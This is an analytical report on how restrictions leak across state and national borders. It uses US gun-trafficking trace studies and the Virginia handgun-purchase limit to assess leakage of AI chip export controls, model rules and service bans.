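# How AI rules leak across state and national borders, and what gun trafficking shows about limiting it

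## What leakage is and which rules it affects

Leakage occurs when goods, services or activity that one jurisdiction restricts still reach it, or continue to serve it, through another jurisdiction with weaker rules. Economists have studied it in climate policy and in the trade in cigarettes, petrol and guns. It has become an issue for artificial intelligence because US states and national governments now restrict AI separately, and files and web services cross borders more easily than guns. The gun trade between US states is still a more instructive starting point, because the federal government can often trace a gun that police recover to the shop that first sold it.

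On March 18, 2021, a man from Hammond, Indiana, which borders Chicago, bought a semiautomatic pistol from a licensed dealer there and certified that he was the actual buyer. According to the Justice Department's *Indiana Man Sentenced to Two and a Half Years in Federal Prison*, he was buying it for an Illinois resident whom he knew to have a felony conviction, and he handed the gun over soon afterwards. On August 7, a gunman used it to kill the Chicago police officer Ella French and seriously wound her partner during a traffic stop. The economist Knight (2011), in *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities*, reports that Illinois had eight of ten state laws that restrict gun trafficking, and lists Indiana among its neighbours with relatively weak ones. The case does not establish that Indiana's weaker laws mattered, because the buyer lived in Hammond and federal law forbade the purchase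 in both states. Testing whether traffickers respond to state law requires data on many guns.

Exporting the most advanced AI chips to China requires a US government licence, but buying them inside the United States does not. In October 2025 a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that he and others used falsified shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Because the figure includes attempts, it overstates what arrived. A separate complaint against another man alleges, without any admission, that his associates obtained chips through straw purchasers, people who buy on someone else's behalf, as the man in Hammond did.

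Illinois wrote its gun laws for its own territory, while the United States wrote its chip rule to control which chips reach other countries. The pattern is otherwise the same. The item is easy to obtain in one place, the source, and is used in another, the destination, by someone the law was meant to keep from having it.

Leakage is different from a company moving away, although people often confuse the two. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, a brief from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, distinguishes the leakage of emissions from the movement of production or investment, and notes that blurring them lets governments defend protection for domestic industry on environmental grounds. Suppose an AI developer moves its offices from California to Texas. California loses jobs and tax revenue, but leakage occurs only if Californians then get from Texas a product that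 California's rule would have stopped or altered. If the rule applies to everything sold in California, the move doesn't affect whether leakage occurs.

Strict rules can also spread outward. A firm that sells in many places may find it cheaper to build one version to the strictest standard than to maintain several, and customers elsewhere then benefit from a law their own government never passed. This is often called the Brussels effect, after the European Union's regulations. It runs in the opposite direction to the usual kind of leakage, but a definition from the climate literature covers both. The review *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* defines leakage as a policy-induced change in emissions outside a region, which may be positive or negative.

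### The leakage rate and the import share

The usual measure also comes from climate policy. The United Nations' climate panel, IPCC (2007), divides the increase in emissions outside the countries that act by the reduction inside them. For any restricted item the equivalent is:

leakage rate = extra supply from elsewhere ÷ reduction in supply at home

Suppose a state passes a law and its own dealers supply 100 fewer guns a year to people who should not have them. Traffickers respond by bringing in 30 more from other states than they otherwise would have. The leakage rate is 30 percent and the net reduction is 70 guns. At 100 percent, the law would change only where the guns come from. Higher rates are possible in theory. The IPCC cites one modelling study of emissions leakage with results between 25 and 130 percent, depending on the assumptions, and notes that a rate above 100 percent would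 mean more total emissions than with no policy. It adds that other studies point to real-world conditions that make such outcomes unlikely.

A rule can be worth having even if its leakage rate is positive. Resources for the Future gives the example of a country that cuts its emissions by 100 tons. If emissions elsewhere rise by 95 tons, few policymakers will want the policy, even though it still reduces total emissions. If they rise by 20 or 30 tons, the benefit is still considerable, but the policy may fail anyway if debate focuses on the leaked tons.

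Where an increase counts as leakage depends on the harm. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so climate economists count increases in emissions anywhere in the world. For a state gun law, the relevant increase is in guns entering that state. AI rules address both kinds of harm. A ban on a chatbot over its handling of personal data protects a country's own residents, while a rule meant to prevent an AI-assisted biological attack has failed if someone prepares the attack abroad.

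The "extra" amount in the formula is hard to measure because nobody can observe how much would have come in without the rule, so it has to be estimated. Resources for the Future notes that in climate policy, models run before a policy starts tend to give higher leakage rates than studies done afterwards, and that production may shift for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as growing demand in other regions.

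The import share, which is the share of restricted items found in a jurisdiction that came from outside it, is much easier to obtain because it takes only a count. It is also easy to misread as a leakage rate. Suppose a new law in each of three states cuts home supply from 200 guns to 100. Police in each state then find 150 guns, 100 from dealers in the state and 50 from elsewhere, so the import share is one third in all three. The states differ only in how many guns were coming in before the law.

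| | Outside guns before | Outside guns after | Import share after | Leakage rate | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 50 | 50 | one third | 0% | 100 |
| State B | 20 | 50 | one third | 30% | 70 |
| State C | 0 | 50 | one third | 50% | 50 |

State A's import share rose from 20 percent to 33 percent because home supply shrank, though no more guns crossed the border. So even a large rise in the share after a law takes effect is weak evidence of leakage. A small share doesn't rule out a high leakage rate either. If home supply falls from 1,000 guns to 990 while imports rise from zero to 10, the import share is 1 percent and the leakage rate is 100 percent.

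### US gun law and how a trace works

Federal law sets minimum gun rules for the whole country. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun dealers to hold a licence, restricts purchases by "prohibited persons", who include convicted felons and minors, and generally forbids sales across state lines. Until 1994, dealers had little means of checking whether customers were telling the truth about their criminal records. The Brady Act, which took effect that year, required dealers to run background checks. It did not cover people who sell guns only occasionally, a gap usually called the gun show loophole.

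States add to this to varying degrees. Knight cites a count of about 300 state gun laws in 1999. Some states require buyers to get a permit before they can own a gun, which typically involves a separate background check, and some have moved to close the gun show loophole. Others extend the ban on purchases to people with violent misdemeanours, require owners to report lost or stolen guns, or add to federal inspections of dealers. When investigators trace a crime gun to a trafficker, the trafficker allegedly often says it was stolen, an excuse the reporting requirement addresses.

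These differences create a market. Knight repeats one trafficker's account of buying guns legally in Virginia for $150 to $200 and reselling them in New York for $500 to $600, though this is an anecdote, not a measured average. Trafficking investigations by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that polices gun dealers, provide a firmer figure for the size of the illegal trade. Between July 1996 and December 1998, they identified more than 84,000 guns that had passed from legal sale into the secondary market, but this figure doesn't show how many crossed state lines.

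ATF also traces guns. There is no national register of gun sales, so ATF follows the paperwork. Police send it the make, model and serial number of a gun they have recovered. ATF asks the manufacturer or importer which wholesaler received the gun, asks the wholesaler which shop received it, and asks the shop who bought it. The trace ends at this first retail sale. It shows the state where the gun was sold, the state where it was recovered, and usually the time between the two. For the pistol in the French case, these would be Indiana, Illinois and under five months.

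The record omits what happened to a gun between its first sale and its recovery. A pistol that a trafficker drove across a state line a week after the sale counts as an import, and so does one that its lawful owner took along when moving to another state and that a burglar stole ten years later. Trafficking is more likely when the interval between sale and recovery is short, so Knight uses a short interval as a second indicator. The data also exclude guns that the police never recover or ATF cannot trace. ATF does not publish the individual records, and Knight worked from state-level totals for 2009, in which guns tended to move from states with weak laws to states with strict ones. Researchers can calculate import shares directly from such totals, but they need further assumptions to estimate a leakage rate.

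### Weights, computing power and services

Most of the AI rules at issue concern general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Such AI can cross a border in three forms.

One thing that can leak is the model itself, in practice a very large file of numbers called weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, describes weights as parameters that scale the signals between artificial neurons and so determine how an input becomes an output. Training a model means finding those numbers, which is expensive, but copying them costs almost nothing, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, and these models are called open-weight. Others keep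 theirs on guarded servers, and nearly all the laws and commitments CSIS compares require developers to protect weights from unauthorised access.

Computing power, or compute, means the specialised chips that train and run models, along with time on those chips. Of the three forms, a chip is the most like a gun, because a factory makes it and somebody has to ship it. Diversion means sending controlled chips to a prohibited destination through a permitted one. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises an indictment alleging such a scheme, in which a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and sent many of them on to China. A customer may not need the chip itself, because data centres rent out time on their machines over the internet. This remote access lets a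 firm in one country train a model on hardware that stays in another.

When AI is offered as a service, the user types a question into an app or a website, and the provider's computers run the model and send back the answer. The weights and chips stay where they are, so the provider keeps some control over who uses the model and can refuse users who appear to be in a particular place, a practice known as geoblocking.

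### AI restrictions as of late 2026

Three US states have laws on the developers of the most powerful, or "frontier", models. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act that December. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with a law modelled on the other two, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). All three laws require developers to assess the risk of catastrophic harm, take measures against it and publish a safety framework. According to CSIS, the state bills generally set a very high threshold for catastrophe, of more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Illinois also requires a third-party evaluation, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether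 they used one. None of the three laws bans a model outright, so leakage would mean residents using a powerful model whose developer had skipped the required precautions. Such use is harder to count than trafficked guns.

States have also passed laws on chatbots. California and New York, for instance, require operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to tell users they are not talking to a human and to have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide.

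Some national governments have barred particular services. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek after the company gave what the authority considered a wholly inadequate account of how it used personal data, Reuters reported. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before. According to ThePrint, it seemed to keep working for Italians who had already installed it, and people in Britain and other EU countries could still download it. The website was also still reachable from Italy on the day of the order, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's note *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*.

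US export controls are the most elaborate of these restrictions, and they changed on November 19, 2026. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a licence requirement for chips bound for a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows it will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. US-based companies that meet reporting conditions are exempt from this second requirement. The document also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the Biden administration that the government never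 enforced.

The United States has applied export controls to AI models as well as chips. CSIS reports that the federal government issued a directive on June 12, 2026, that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two models made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic restored both on July 1.

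## How guns move from weakly to strictly regulated states

The trafficker who bought guns in Virginia and resold them in New York made between $300 and $450 on each, before expenses such as the drive and perhaps a straw purchaser's fee. The trafficker also risked arrest. The expenses and the risk depended partly on Virginia's gun law, because stricter requirements for buyers and dealers make it slower and riskier to collect guns for resale. Knight turns this calculation into a model that can be tested with trace data.

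Earlier studies found that cities with strict gun laws import more of their crime guns, and that states with weak laws export more. Knight points out that neither finding shows that guns move from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, because the strict cities might be importing from other strict states. Testing this requires looking at gun flows between pairs of states.

### A trafficker's choice of source

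Take someone who sells guns illegally in one destination state. This trafficker can buy them at home, buy them in another state or stay out of the business. Knight writes the gain from buying in a given state s as

V(s) = a + b·P − γ·r(s) + c·X(s) − h(s) + u(s) + ε(s)

P is the street price in the destination, and b is how strongly traffickers respond to it. The term r(s) is the strictness of the source state's law, which Knight measures by counting how many of ten anti-trafficking laws the state has. The coefficient γ (gamma) is the cost each law adds for the trafficker, and the main purpose is to estimate it. X(s) covers measured features of the source, such as population and area, with c as their weight, and u(s) covers unmeasured features. The term a is a constant. The last term, ε(s), differs between traffickers, since one may have a cousin in Georgia and another a friendly dealer in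 Ohio.

The travel cost, h(s), is zero for purchases at home. For any other state it is

h(s) = δ + λ·t(s)

where t(s) is the distance and λ the cost of each unit of distance. The fixed cost δ applies to any trip across a state border, however short. Knight includes it because reselling guns across state lines can expose a trafficker to federal law.

A standard assumption about how ε varies turns these gains into the probability that a trafficker buys in state s:

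Pr(s) = exp[v(s)] ÷ (1 + Σ exp[v(k)])

Here v(s) is V(s) without ε, and the sum runs over every state k, including the home state. The 1 represents the option of not trafficking, whose gain Knight sets at zero. If γ is positive, a new law in Virginia leads some traffickers to switch to Georgia and others to quit, so fewer guns reach New York and the price there rises. If γ is zero, traffickers ignore state law, so a new law in Virginia has no effect on New York.

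### Estimates from the 2009 traces

Knight had no state-by-state data on street prices, but comparing two sources for the same destination removes the need for them. Divide the probability of buying in s by the probability of buying at home. The denominators cancel, and so does P, since in the model a gun fetches the same price in New York wherever it came from. Taking logarithms leaves an equation that ordinary regression can estimate:

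ln m(s) − ln m(d) = −δ − γ·[r(s) − r(d)] − λ·t(s) + c·[X(s) − X(d)] + error

Of the guns police recovered in the destination, m(s) is the number ATF traced to state s, and m(d) is the number it traced to the destination itself. Trade economists use similar "gravity" equations, in which trade between two places grows with their size and shrinks with the distance between them.

The data cover 2009, when ATF successfully traced 145,321 guns (The Journalist's Resource, *How state policy affects how guns move between states*). About one third came from a dealer in another state. Knight leaves out Alaska and Hawaii and includes the District of Columbia, which makes 49 possible sources for each of 49 destinations. According to Brown University (2011), the largest flow between two states was from Indiana to Illinois, with more than 1,000 guns, and New York's main out-of-state sources were Florida,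 Georgia and Virginia.

| Change | Estimate | Effect on guns from that source, relative to guns from home |
|---|---|---|
| One more law in the source | γ = 0.130 | 12% fewer |
| 1,000 km more distance | λ = 0.546 | 42% fewer |
| Crossing any state border | δ = 4.287 | 99% fewer |

Traffickers seem to respond to state law. The equation uses the difference between the two states' laws, so one more law in the destination raises imports relative to home purchases by about 14 percent, and one more in the source has the opposite effect. Knight calculates that moving the source about 230 kilometres closer would raise imports by the same amount (dividing 0.130 by 0.546 gives slightly more). Knight's 2013 published version reaches the same main conclusions. In its online appendix, Knight again obtains 0.130, both when the regression allows for a shared border and when it sorts distances into bands.

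The law's equivalent in kilometres is less stable than its estimated effect, γ, which stays between 0.12 and 0.14 in most of Knight's checks. Most of the decline in gun flows with distance occurs within the first 1,000 kilometres, and beyond 2,000 extra distance hardly matters. Among pairs of states that the appendix counts as less than 1,000 kilometres apart, one law has the same effect as only about 115 kilometres of distance. With a control for migration between states, which accounts for much of the effect otherwise attributed to distance, the equivalent is about 530 kilometres.

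The border cost is by far the largest number in the table. It is equivalent to 33 laws on an index that has only ten, so even a very strict state next to a very lax one will usually get more of its guns from its own dealers than from that neighbour. Imports still reach a third of the total because they come from 48 other sources combined. The estimate also overstates how much a border hinders traffickers, because the traces include many guns that were never trafficked and stayed near where they were sold.

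More than a fifth of the state pairs had no traced guns moving between them. Distance predicts which pairs these were, but the difference in laws does not. State law appears to affect how many guns move along a route but not whether the route exists.

### New Jersey's ten laws work like eight

New Jersey had all ten laws on the index in 2009, and most of its neighbours had far fewer. To measure how much this weakened New Jersey's rules, Knight imagines that every state adopts all ten laws. Fewer guns would then reach New Jersey, because traffickers could not find weaker laws elsewhere. Knight then imagines all states relaxing their laws together until the supply to New Jersey returns to its actual level. The shared index value at that point is the state's effective stringency, which is 8.2 for New Jersey.

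The formula is easiest to read in two steps. The first finds the weight of each source k for a given destination, meaning the share of trafficked guns it would supply if every state had the same law:

w(k) = exp[c·X(k) − h(k)] ÷ Σ exp[c·X(j) − h(j)]

A large state nearby has a high weight, a small distant one almost none, and the destination itself usually has the highest because it has no border to cross. The second step averages the laws using these weights:

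effective stringency = −(1/γ) · ln Σ w(k)·exp[−γ·r(k)]

The exponential gives lax sources more influence than their weights alone would. Suppose a state with ten laws has a weight of 70 percent in its own supply, and a neighbour with no laws has the other 30 percent. An ordinary weighted average would be 7, but the formula gives about 5.5 because it accounts for traffickers shifting towards the easier source.

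| Destination | Laws on the index | Effective stringency |
|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia | 9 | 5.0 |
| New Jersey | 10 | 8.2 |
| New York | 10 | 8.9 |
| Illinois | 8 | 6.9 |
| California | 8 | 7.6 |
| Indiana | 3 | 3.1 |
| Vermont | 1 | 2.5 |
| Texas | 0 | 0.2 |

Small places lose the most strictness because a larger share of their guns comes from outside. California, which is large and far from most other states, keeps nearly all of its strictness. Vermont, by contrast, has one gun law but benefits from the stricter laws around it. On these estimates, guns from elsewhere weaken the effect of a strict state's laws but don't eliminate it.

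### From traced guns to a leakage rate

Traces record guns that someone bought, so they cannot show how many criminals went without one. Knight therefore uses the share of robberies involving a gun, taken from FBI data, as a rough measure of how many criminals have guns. In 2009 this share averaged about 40 percent across states, ranging from 19 percent in New Hampshire to 61 percent in Georgia. If every state had New Jersey's laws, New Jersey's share would fall from 31 to 27 percent in a version of the model with fixed street prices, and from 34 to 30 percent in a version that lets prices adjust.

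The second version matters because stricter laws elsewhere might raise the price of guns without reducing the number criminals buy. In that case, New Jersey would gain nothing from a new law in Virginia. Knight finds that among states with similar gun laws, those near states with weaker laws have more armed robberies, which suggests that buyers do respond to price. The test uses 49 observations from one year.

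Knight does not calculate a leakage rate, but the fixed-price version implies one. In a state with roughly average figures, 40 of every 100 criminals have a gun, and a third of those guns come from outside. About 27 criminals have guns from home, 13 have imported ones and 60 have none. If the state tightens its law slightly, some traffickers stop buying from its dealers. The formula splits these traffickers between importing and dropping out in the ratio 13 to 60, so the leakage rate is 13/73, or 18 percent. The same calculation gives about 25 percent for New Jersey, where imports make up much more of the supply.

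These percentages assume that the proportional rule holds. A trafficker who can no longer buy easily at home may be much more likely to drive to the next state than to quit, in which case the true rate would be higher. Knight tests a looser form of the rule and finds that sources in the same region are closer substitutes than the simple formula allows, but still finds a similar effect of gun laws. Traces cover only recovered guns, so they cannot show how many traffickers quit.

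### Later studies of networks, highways and deaths

Takada, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states*, tracked the movement of guns among all 50 states from 2010 to 2017. They linked two states in any year when at least 100 guns sold in one turned up in the other, then counted each state's links. The largest flows were between neighbouring states, led by Arizona to California, with an average of 1,332 guns a year, and Indiana to Illinois, with 1,173. New York's large suppliers were again mostly distant states, with 451 guns a year coming from Virginia, 391 from Georgia and 360 from Florida.

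States had 26 gun laws on average in this study, which uses a much longer list than Knight's. With each additional 25 laws (one standard deviation), a state was a source of guns for 42 percent fewer states (a rate ratio of 0.58) and a destination for guns from 73 percent more (a ratio of 1.73). The destination result held at every threshold Takada and colleagues used for counting a link between states, but the source result lost statistical significance when they lowered the threshold from 100 guns to 50 or 60.

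Counting links can also make it hard to separate the effects of population and strict laws. Populous states are more likely to pass the 100-gun threshold with many partners, and several of them, such as California, New York and Illinois, also have strict laws. The study adjusts for area and density but not for population itself.

Figures per resident give a different picture. Roberts, Hoofnagle and colleagues (2024), in *Interstate Highway Connections and Traced Gun Transfers*, counted 526,801 guns that ATF traced across state lines within the 48 contiguous states between 2010 and 2019, and they list each state's inflow and outflow per million people. Sorting those states by Knight's 2009 index gives these simple averages:

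| States | Guns in, per million people a year | Guns out, per million people a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten states with seven or more laws | 184 | 63 |
| Eleven states with no laws on the index | 165 | 314 |

The strict states send out a fifth as many guns per resident as the lax ones and take in only slightly more. Individual states vary widely (Maryland receives 423 guns per million people and Connecticut 82), and some laws changed after 2009. Even so, the averages suggest that strict laws reduce a state's exports much more than they increase its imports. If many guns were leaking into strict states, the gap in the first column would normally be larger, unless those states would otherwise have had unusually low inflows.

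Roberts and colleagues mainly set out to test the "Iron Pipeline", the popular name for Interstate 95, which runs up the East Coast from Florida to Maine. New Jersey received almost 11 times as many guns from states to its south on the highway as from states without that connection. Most of the difference came from geography. After adjusting for population, distance and whether states share a border, the researchers estimated a ratio of 2.8, with a plausible range from 1.0 to 7.7. The ratio was 3.1 for Maryland and 2.2 for New York, though New York's range included the possibility of no effect. Connecticut and New Hampshire received fewer guns than expected from states along the highway. The study covers both directions of 13 highways and up to 14 states on each, so a few positive results would appear by chance. Its results support a pipeline into New Jersey and Maryland more than one along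 the whole coast.

Two studies link a state's gun laws to gun deaths in other states. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *State Gun Laws May Help Curb Violence Across State Lines* describes an analysis of county data from 2000 to 2014 that associated weak laws in one state with more gun homicides in neighbouring ones. Liu, Siegel and Sen (2022), in *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States*, examined 48 states from 2000 to 2019 and gave nearby states more weight than distant ones. They estimate that, through effects across state lines alone, there would be 10.6 fewer gun deaths per 100,000 people if every state required a permit to buy any gun than if none did.

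That number is too large to take literally. The actual rate of gun deaths over the period was 10.8 per 100,000, so the estimate implies that permit laws in other states would prevent nearly all of them. For homicides alone, the estimate is 9.0 per 100,000, more than twice the median state's rate of 3.6. Liu and colleagues note that many states hardly changed their laws in those years and that some passed several at once, which makes the effect of any one law hard to isolate. The direction of the estimate agrees with Knight's results, but its size adds little to them.

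### Which guns get traced

All the flow estimates depend on which guns police ask ATF to trace and which traces succeed. The disclaimer to ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* states that police trace only some of the guns used in crime, and that some traced guns were not used in crime. In 2009, weapons offences, mostly illegal possession, accounted for 38 percent of traced guns and homicide for 3 percent. The mix has not changed much. Asher (2026), in *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story*, reports that nearly 10 percent of traces follow a violent crime and 7 percent a drug offence, while many of the rest involve guns that police merely found or were investigating. Knight argues that possession cases are still informative because most people facing felony weapons charges have been arrested before.

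The way police choose which guns to trace could explain some of Knight's result. Strict states often keep databases of their own gun buyers and permits. If police check those first and send ATF only the guns they can't identify, the state's traces will include too few local guns and its import share will look too high. Knight deals with this by comparing only the outside sources of each destination with one another, so the number of local guns no longer matters. The estimated effect of a law in the source state hardly changes, at 0.120. This protects the estimate of γ, but published import shares for strict states may still be too high.

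Failed traces are a smaller problem than they used to be. In 2009 police submitted about 240,000 guns, and ATF identified the source of 60 percent. Some of the rest had no legible serial number, and others were so old that the dealer no longer had to keep the record. Success rates did not differ much between states, which limits the bias from failed traces. ATF received 654,879 trace requests in the 2025 fiscal year, including requests from foreign police. Asher finds that traces fell slightly in 2025, for the second year running, and that the share of guns ATF traced to a source passed 80 percent for the first time.

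A proposed ATF rule on how long to retain sales records could reverse that improvement. *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (Parsons, 2026), published on a website of the gun-control group Everytown, estimates that the rule could hinder about 50,000 traces a year. Losing the oldest guns from the trace data would also change what the figures measure, because those guns have had the most time to cross a state line without being trafficked.

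The main alternative to trafficking as an explanation for these flows is that owners take their guns with them when they move. Vital City's *New York's Iron Pipeline Problem* reports that the average gun traced in New York State in 2022 had first been sold almost nine years earlier, and in 2019 the average was nearly twelve years. Few guns that old can have come straight from a trafficker. To account for such moves, Knight adds census data on how many people had moved between each pair of states in the previous five years. More guns move along the routes that more people take, but including this data slightly raises the estimated effect of gun laws, from 0.130 to 0.142. A five-year window can't capture a move from ten years earlier, though migration between states probably follows similar routes from one period to the next.

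Knight's second indicator is the time between a gun's sale and its recovery. About 25 percent of the crime guns supplied by the states with the weakest laws were recovered within two years of sale, compared with 15 percent for the states with the strictest laws. This indicator is imperfect because quick recoveries also become more common when legal sales rise sharply. Asher reports that more than half of the guns ATF sourced in 2020, 2021 and 2022 were under three years old, which he attributes to the surge in gun buying that began in 2020.

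### The objection that most crime guns are local

Most traced guns come from the state where police recover them, and gun-rights advocates often argue that blaming other states' laws is therefore an excuse. Two thirds of the guns in Knight's data came from the state where they were recovered. More recently, Everytown's *Nearly three-quarters of trafficked guns are recovered in crimes* puts the share at almost three quarters, citing a 2023 ATF report. Everytown calls these guns "trafficked", although the ATF report's title refers to recovered and traced crime guns in general. A summary by the law firm Suzuki Law Offices gives the figure as 72 percent of about 2.3 million guns.

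The national figure, however, combines very different states. A criminal in Texas has little reason to import a gun, and Texas accounts for a large part of the total. Police there recovered 48,332 crime guns in 2022, more than in any other state, according to The Smoking Gun's *ATF publishes new crime gun tracing data for 2022*. In New Jersey, only 22.8 percent of guns traced between 2006 and 2016 came from within the state, according to Boston University. Even if local database checks distort that number, it is some 50 points below the national average, too wide a gap for the objection to hold in New Jersey.

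New Jersey's import share is more than double the national one, mainly because so few guns come from the state's own dealers. The high share doesn't show that its laws fail. New Jersey takes in 208 guns per million people a year, only around a quarter more than the 48-state average of about 170. Its dealers' guns are also scarce in other states. In 2022, only 52 guns from New Jersey turned up in another state within three years of purchase, and only 72 from New York did.

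The objection is strongest as a point about priorities. In most of the country, stopping every gun at the state line would leave most of the supply untouched, and a state with lax laws would gain more by changing its own rules than by getting its neighbours to change theirs.

### Correlation and cause

Knight compares states in a single year, and states with weak gun laws differ from the rest in other ways. Many of their residents own guns, so thieves have more to steal and private sellers have more to sell. Guns might flow out of these states because they are plentiful there, whatever the law. Knight adjusts for population and area but not for gun ownership. Takada and colleagues do adjust for ownership, which they estimate from gun suicides and hunting licences, and the number of laws still matters. In their results, states with more gun owners supplied fewer other states, the opposite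 of what we would expect if plentiful guns explained the flow. However, they describe their findings only as associations.

The expiry of the federal assault weapons ban in September 2004 provides a better test, because it changed the law at the source. California had its own ban, so little changed there, but sales became legal again in Texas, Arizona and New Mexico. *Cross-Border Spillover* (Dube, 2013) compares Mexican municipalities near those three states with municipalities near California. After 2004, homicides, gun homicides and seizures of crime guns all rose more near those three states than near California. Permanent differences between the two groups of municipalities can't explain a gap that opened only when the law changed, but another event that affected one part of the border more than the other could.

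The Mexican case is the best evidence here that weaker law in one place puts more guns into another. In that case, the source relaxed its rules while the destination's stayed the same. A leakage rate describes what happens when the destination tightens its own law, and the only figures for it from the trace studies are the roughly 18 to 25 percent implied by the model.

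## Which gun rules reduced the flow

Most gun rules with a measured effect on trafficking apply in the source state, when a dealer first sells a gun. That sale matters even though a huge number of guns are already in private hands. In *Comprehensive Firearms Tracing*, Cook and Braga (2001) examined handguns that police recovered in 1999 in cities taking part in a federal tracing programme. Of those that ATF could trace, 32 percent had first been sold within the previous three years, although a year's sales of new handguns equal less than 3 percent of the number in circulation. Among these newer guns, the first buyer was also the last holder in only 18 percent of cases where the records named both.

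In Washington, New York and Boston, newer handguns were about as likely as handguns in general to have come from other states. Guns that reach a city with strict gun laws gradually, as owners move or resell them, tend to be old, so this pattern suggests that people were buying new guns elsewhere and bringing them in soon afterwards. Rules that make such purchases harder have a realistic chance of reducing the flow.

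### Virginia's limit of one handgun a month

Virginia dealers had sold 41 percent of a sample of guns that police seized in New York City in 1991. At the time, a customer in Virginia could buy any number of handguns at once. One trafficker, Edward Daily, hired several straw purchasers, who bought about 150 handguns in Virginia and North Carolina. He traded the guns in New York for cash and drugs, at a profit of $300 on small handguns and $600 on more powerful ones.

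From July 1993, Virginia allowed private buyers only one handgun every 30 days. Anyone who wanted more, such as a collector, had to apply to the State Police and pass an extra background check. Ordinary checks do little to stop straw purchasers, because traffickers choose people who can pass them. But the limit raised the number of buyers traffickers needed. Daily's 150 handguns would have taken 150 separate monthly purchases under the limit.

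Weil and Knox (1996), in *Effects of limiting handgun purchases on interstate transfer of firearms*, evaluated the law using ATF traces from September 1989 to March 1995. Both worked for the Center to Prevent Handgun Violence, a gun-control group. Among traced guns sold by dealers in eight southeastern states (Virginia, the Carolinas, Georgia, Florida, Alabama, Mississippi and Tennessee), they compared Virginia's share of those bought before the law with its share of those bought afterwards. Their full report appears in the Virginia State Crime Commission's *Study on Virginia's Law on Handgun Purchase Limits* (1996).

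| Where police recovered the gun | Virginia's share, bought before the law | Virginia's share, bought after | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the United States | 27.0% | 19.0% | 0.64 |
| Five northeastern states | 34.8% | 15.5% | 0.34 |
| New York | 38.2% | 15.3% | 0.29 |
| New Jersey | 28.7% | 17.7% | 0.53 |
| Massachusetts | 18.0% | 5.9% | 0.28 |

The odds ratio compares the odds that a southeastern gun came from Virginia after the law with the odds before it. For the Northeast, the odds fell by 66 percent, and Virginia's share of southeastern guns fell by a little over half. Connecticut and Rhode Island, the other two northeastern states, had too few guns to analyze separately.

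According to the full report, among guns from southeastern dealers seized in those northeastern states, Virginia's share fell from 35 percent (1,103 of 3,169) before the law to 16 percent (142 of 919) after it. People often misquote this result. The Virginian-Pilot's *1-Handgun-a-Month Law Cut Gun Traffic, Study Says* (1996) reported the percentages as Virginia's share of all guns seized in those states. The Commission's own summary contains the same mistake, and the abstract of the journal article is easy to misread in the same way. A caption in The Virginian-Pilot's *Study Shows State Law Is Disruptive to Gun-Trafficking* (1995) had described the percentages correctly.

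Virginia's share alone doesn't show how much the total supply fell. Suppose southeastern dealers supplied 100 guns to the Northeast before the law, 35 from Virginia and 65 from the other states. If the other states still supplied 65 afterward, a Virginia share of 15.5 percent would mean about 12 guns from Virginia and 77 in total, a reduction of 23 percent. But if traffickers replaced every lost Virginia gun with one from Georgia or Florida, the total would still be 100 with the same Virginia share of 15.5 percent. The reduction could therefore be anywhere from zero to almost a quarter, and the range would be wider if supply from the other states was changing for unrelated reasons.

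Some replacement probably occurred. The Commission heard that multiple purchases had risen in Georgia, which became the leading source in the Southeast. An ATF spokesman told the Associated Press that some traffickers had turned to private sellers, and the State Police confirmed that the limit applied only to licensed dealers. Virginia was still the largest source of traced guns in neighboring Washington, DC, in 1994, at 29.6 percent. Weil acknowledged that traffickers were going to their "next best source". If that source was more expensive or further away, as Knight's model would predict, some of them would have bought less or given up. Weil and Knox had no data on how many did.

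Virginia changed other rules at about the same time. In 1994 it stopped dealers from selling to people whose driving licence was less than 30 days old, unless they could show that they had held one before. This closed a route that traffickers had used. In 1991, for example, a man from the Bronx got a Virginia licence, bought five cheap pistols within a short time and sold them in New York. The state also introduced a minimum sentence of five years for buying more than one gun on behalf of people barred from having them. These changes may explain part of the fall.

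Virginia's share fell even though the federal Brady Act should have raised it. From February 1994, the act made buying harder in at least five of the seven comparison states by requiring background checks, which Virginia already had.

Paul Blackman, research coordinator of the National Rifle Association (NRA), told the Commission that ATF had started most of the traces and had turned its investigations away from Virginia dealers once the law passed. If so, fewer Virginia guns would appear in the data even if traffickers had changed nothing. He gave no figures to support his claim. Weil and Knox replied that nobody knows where a gun came from until the trace is complete. Their answer is convincing for guns that New York police find on the street, but less so for guns that ATF seizes while investigating a particular dealer.

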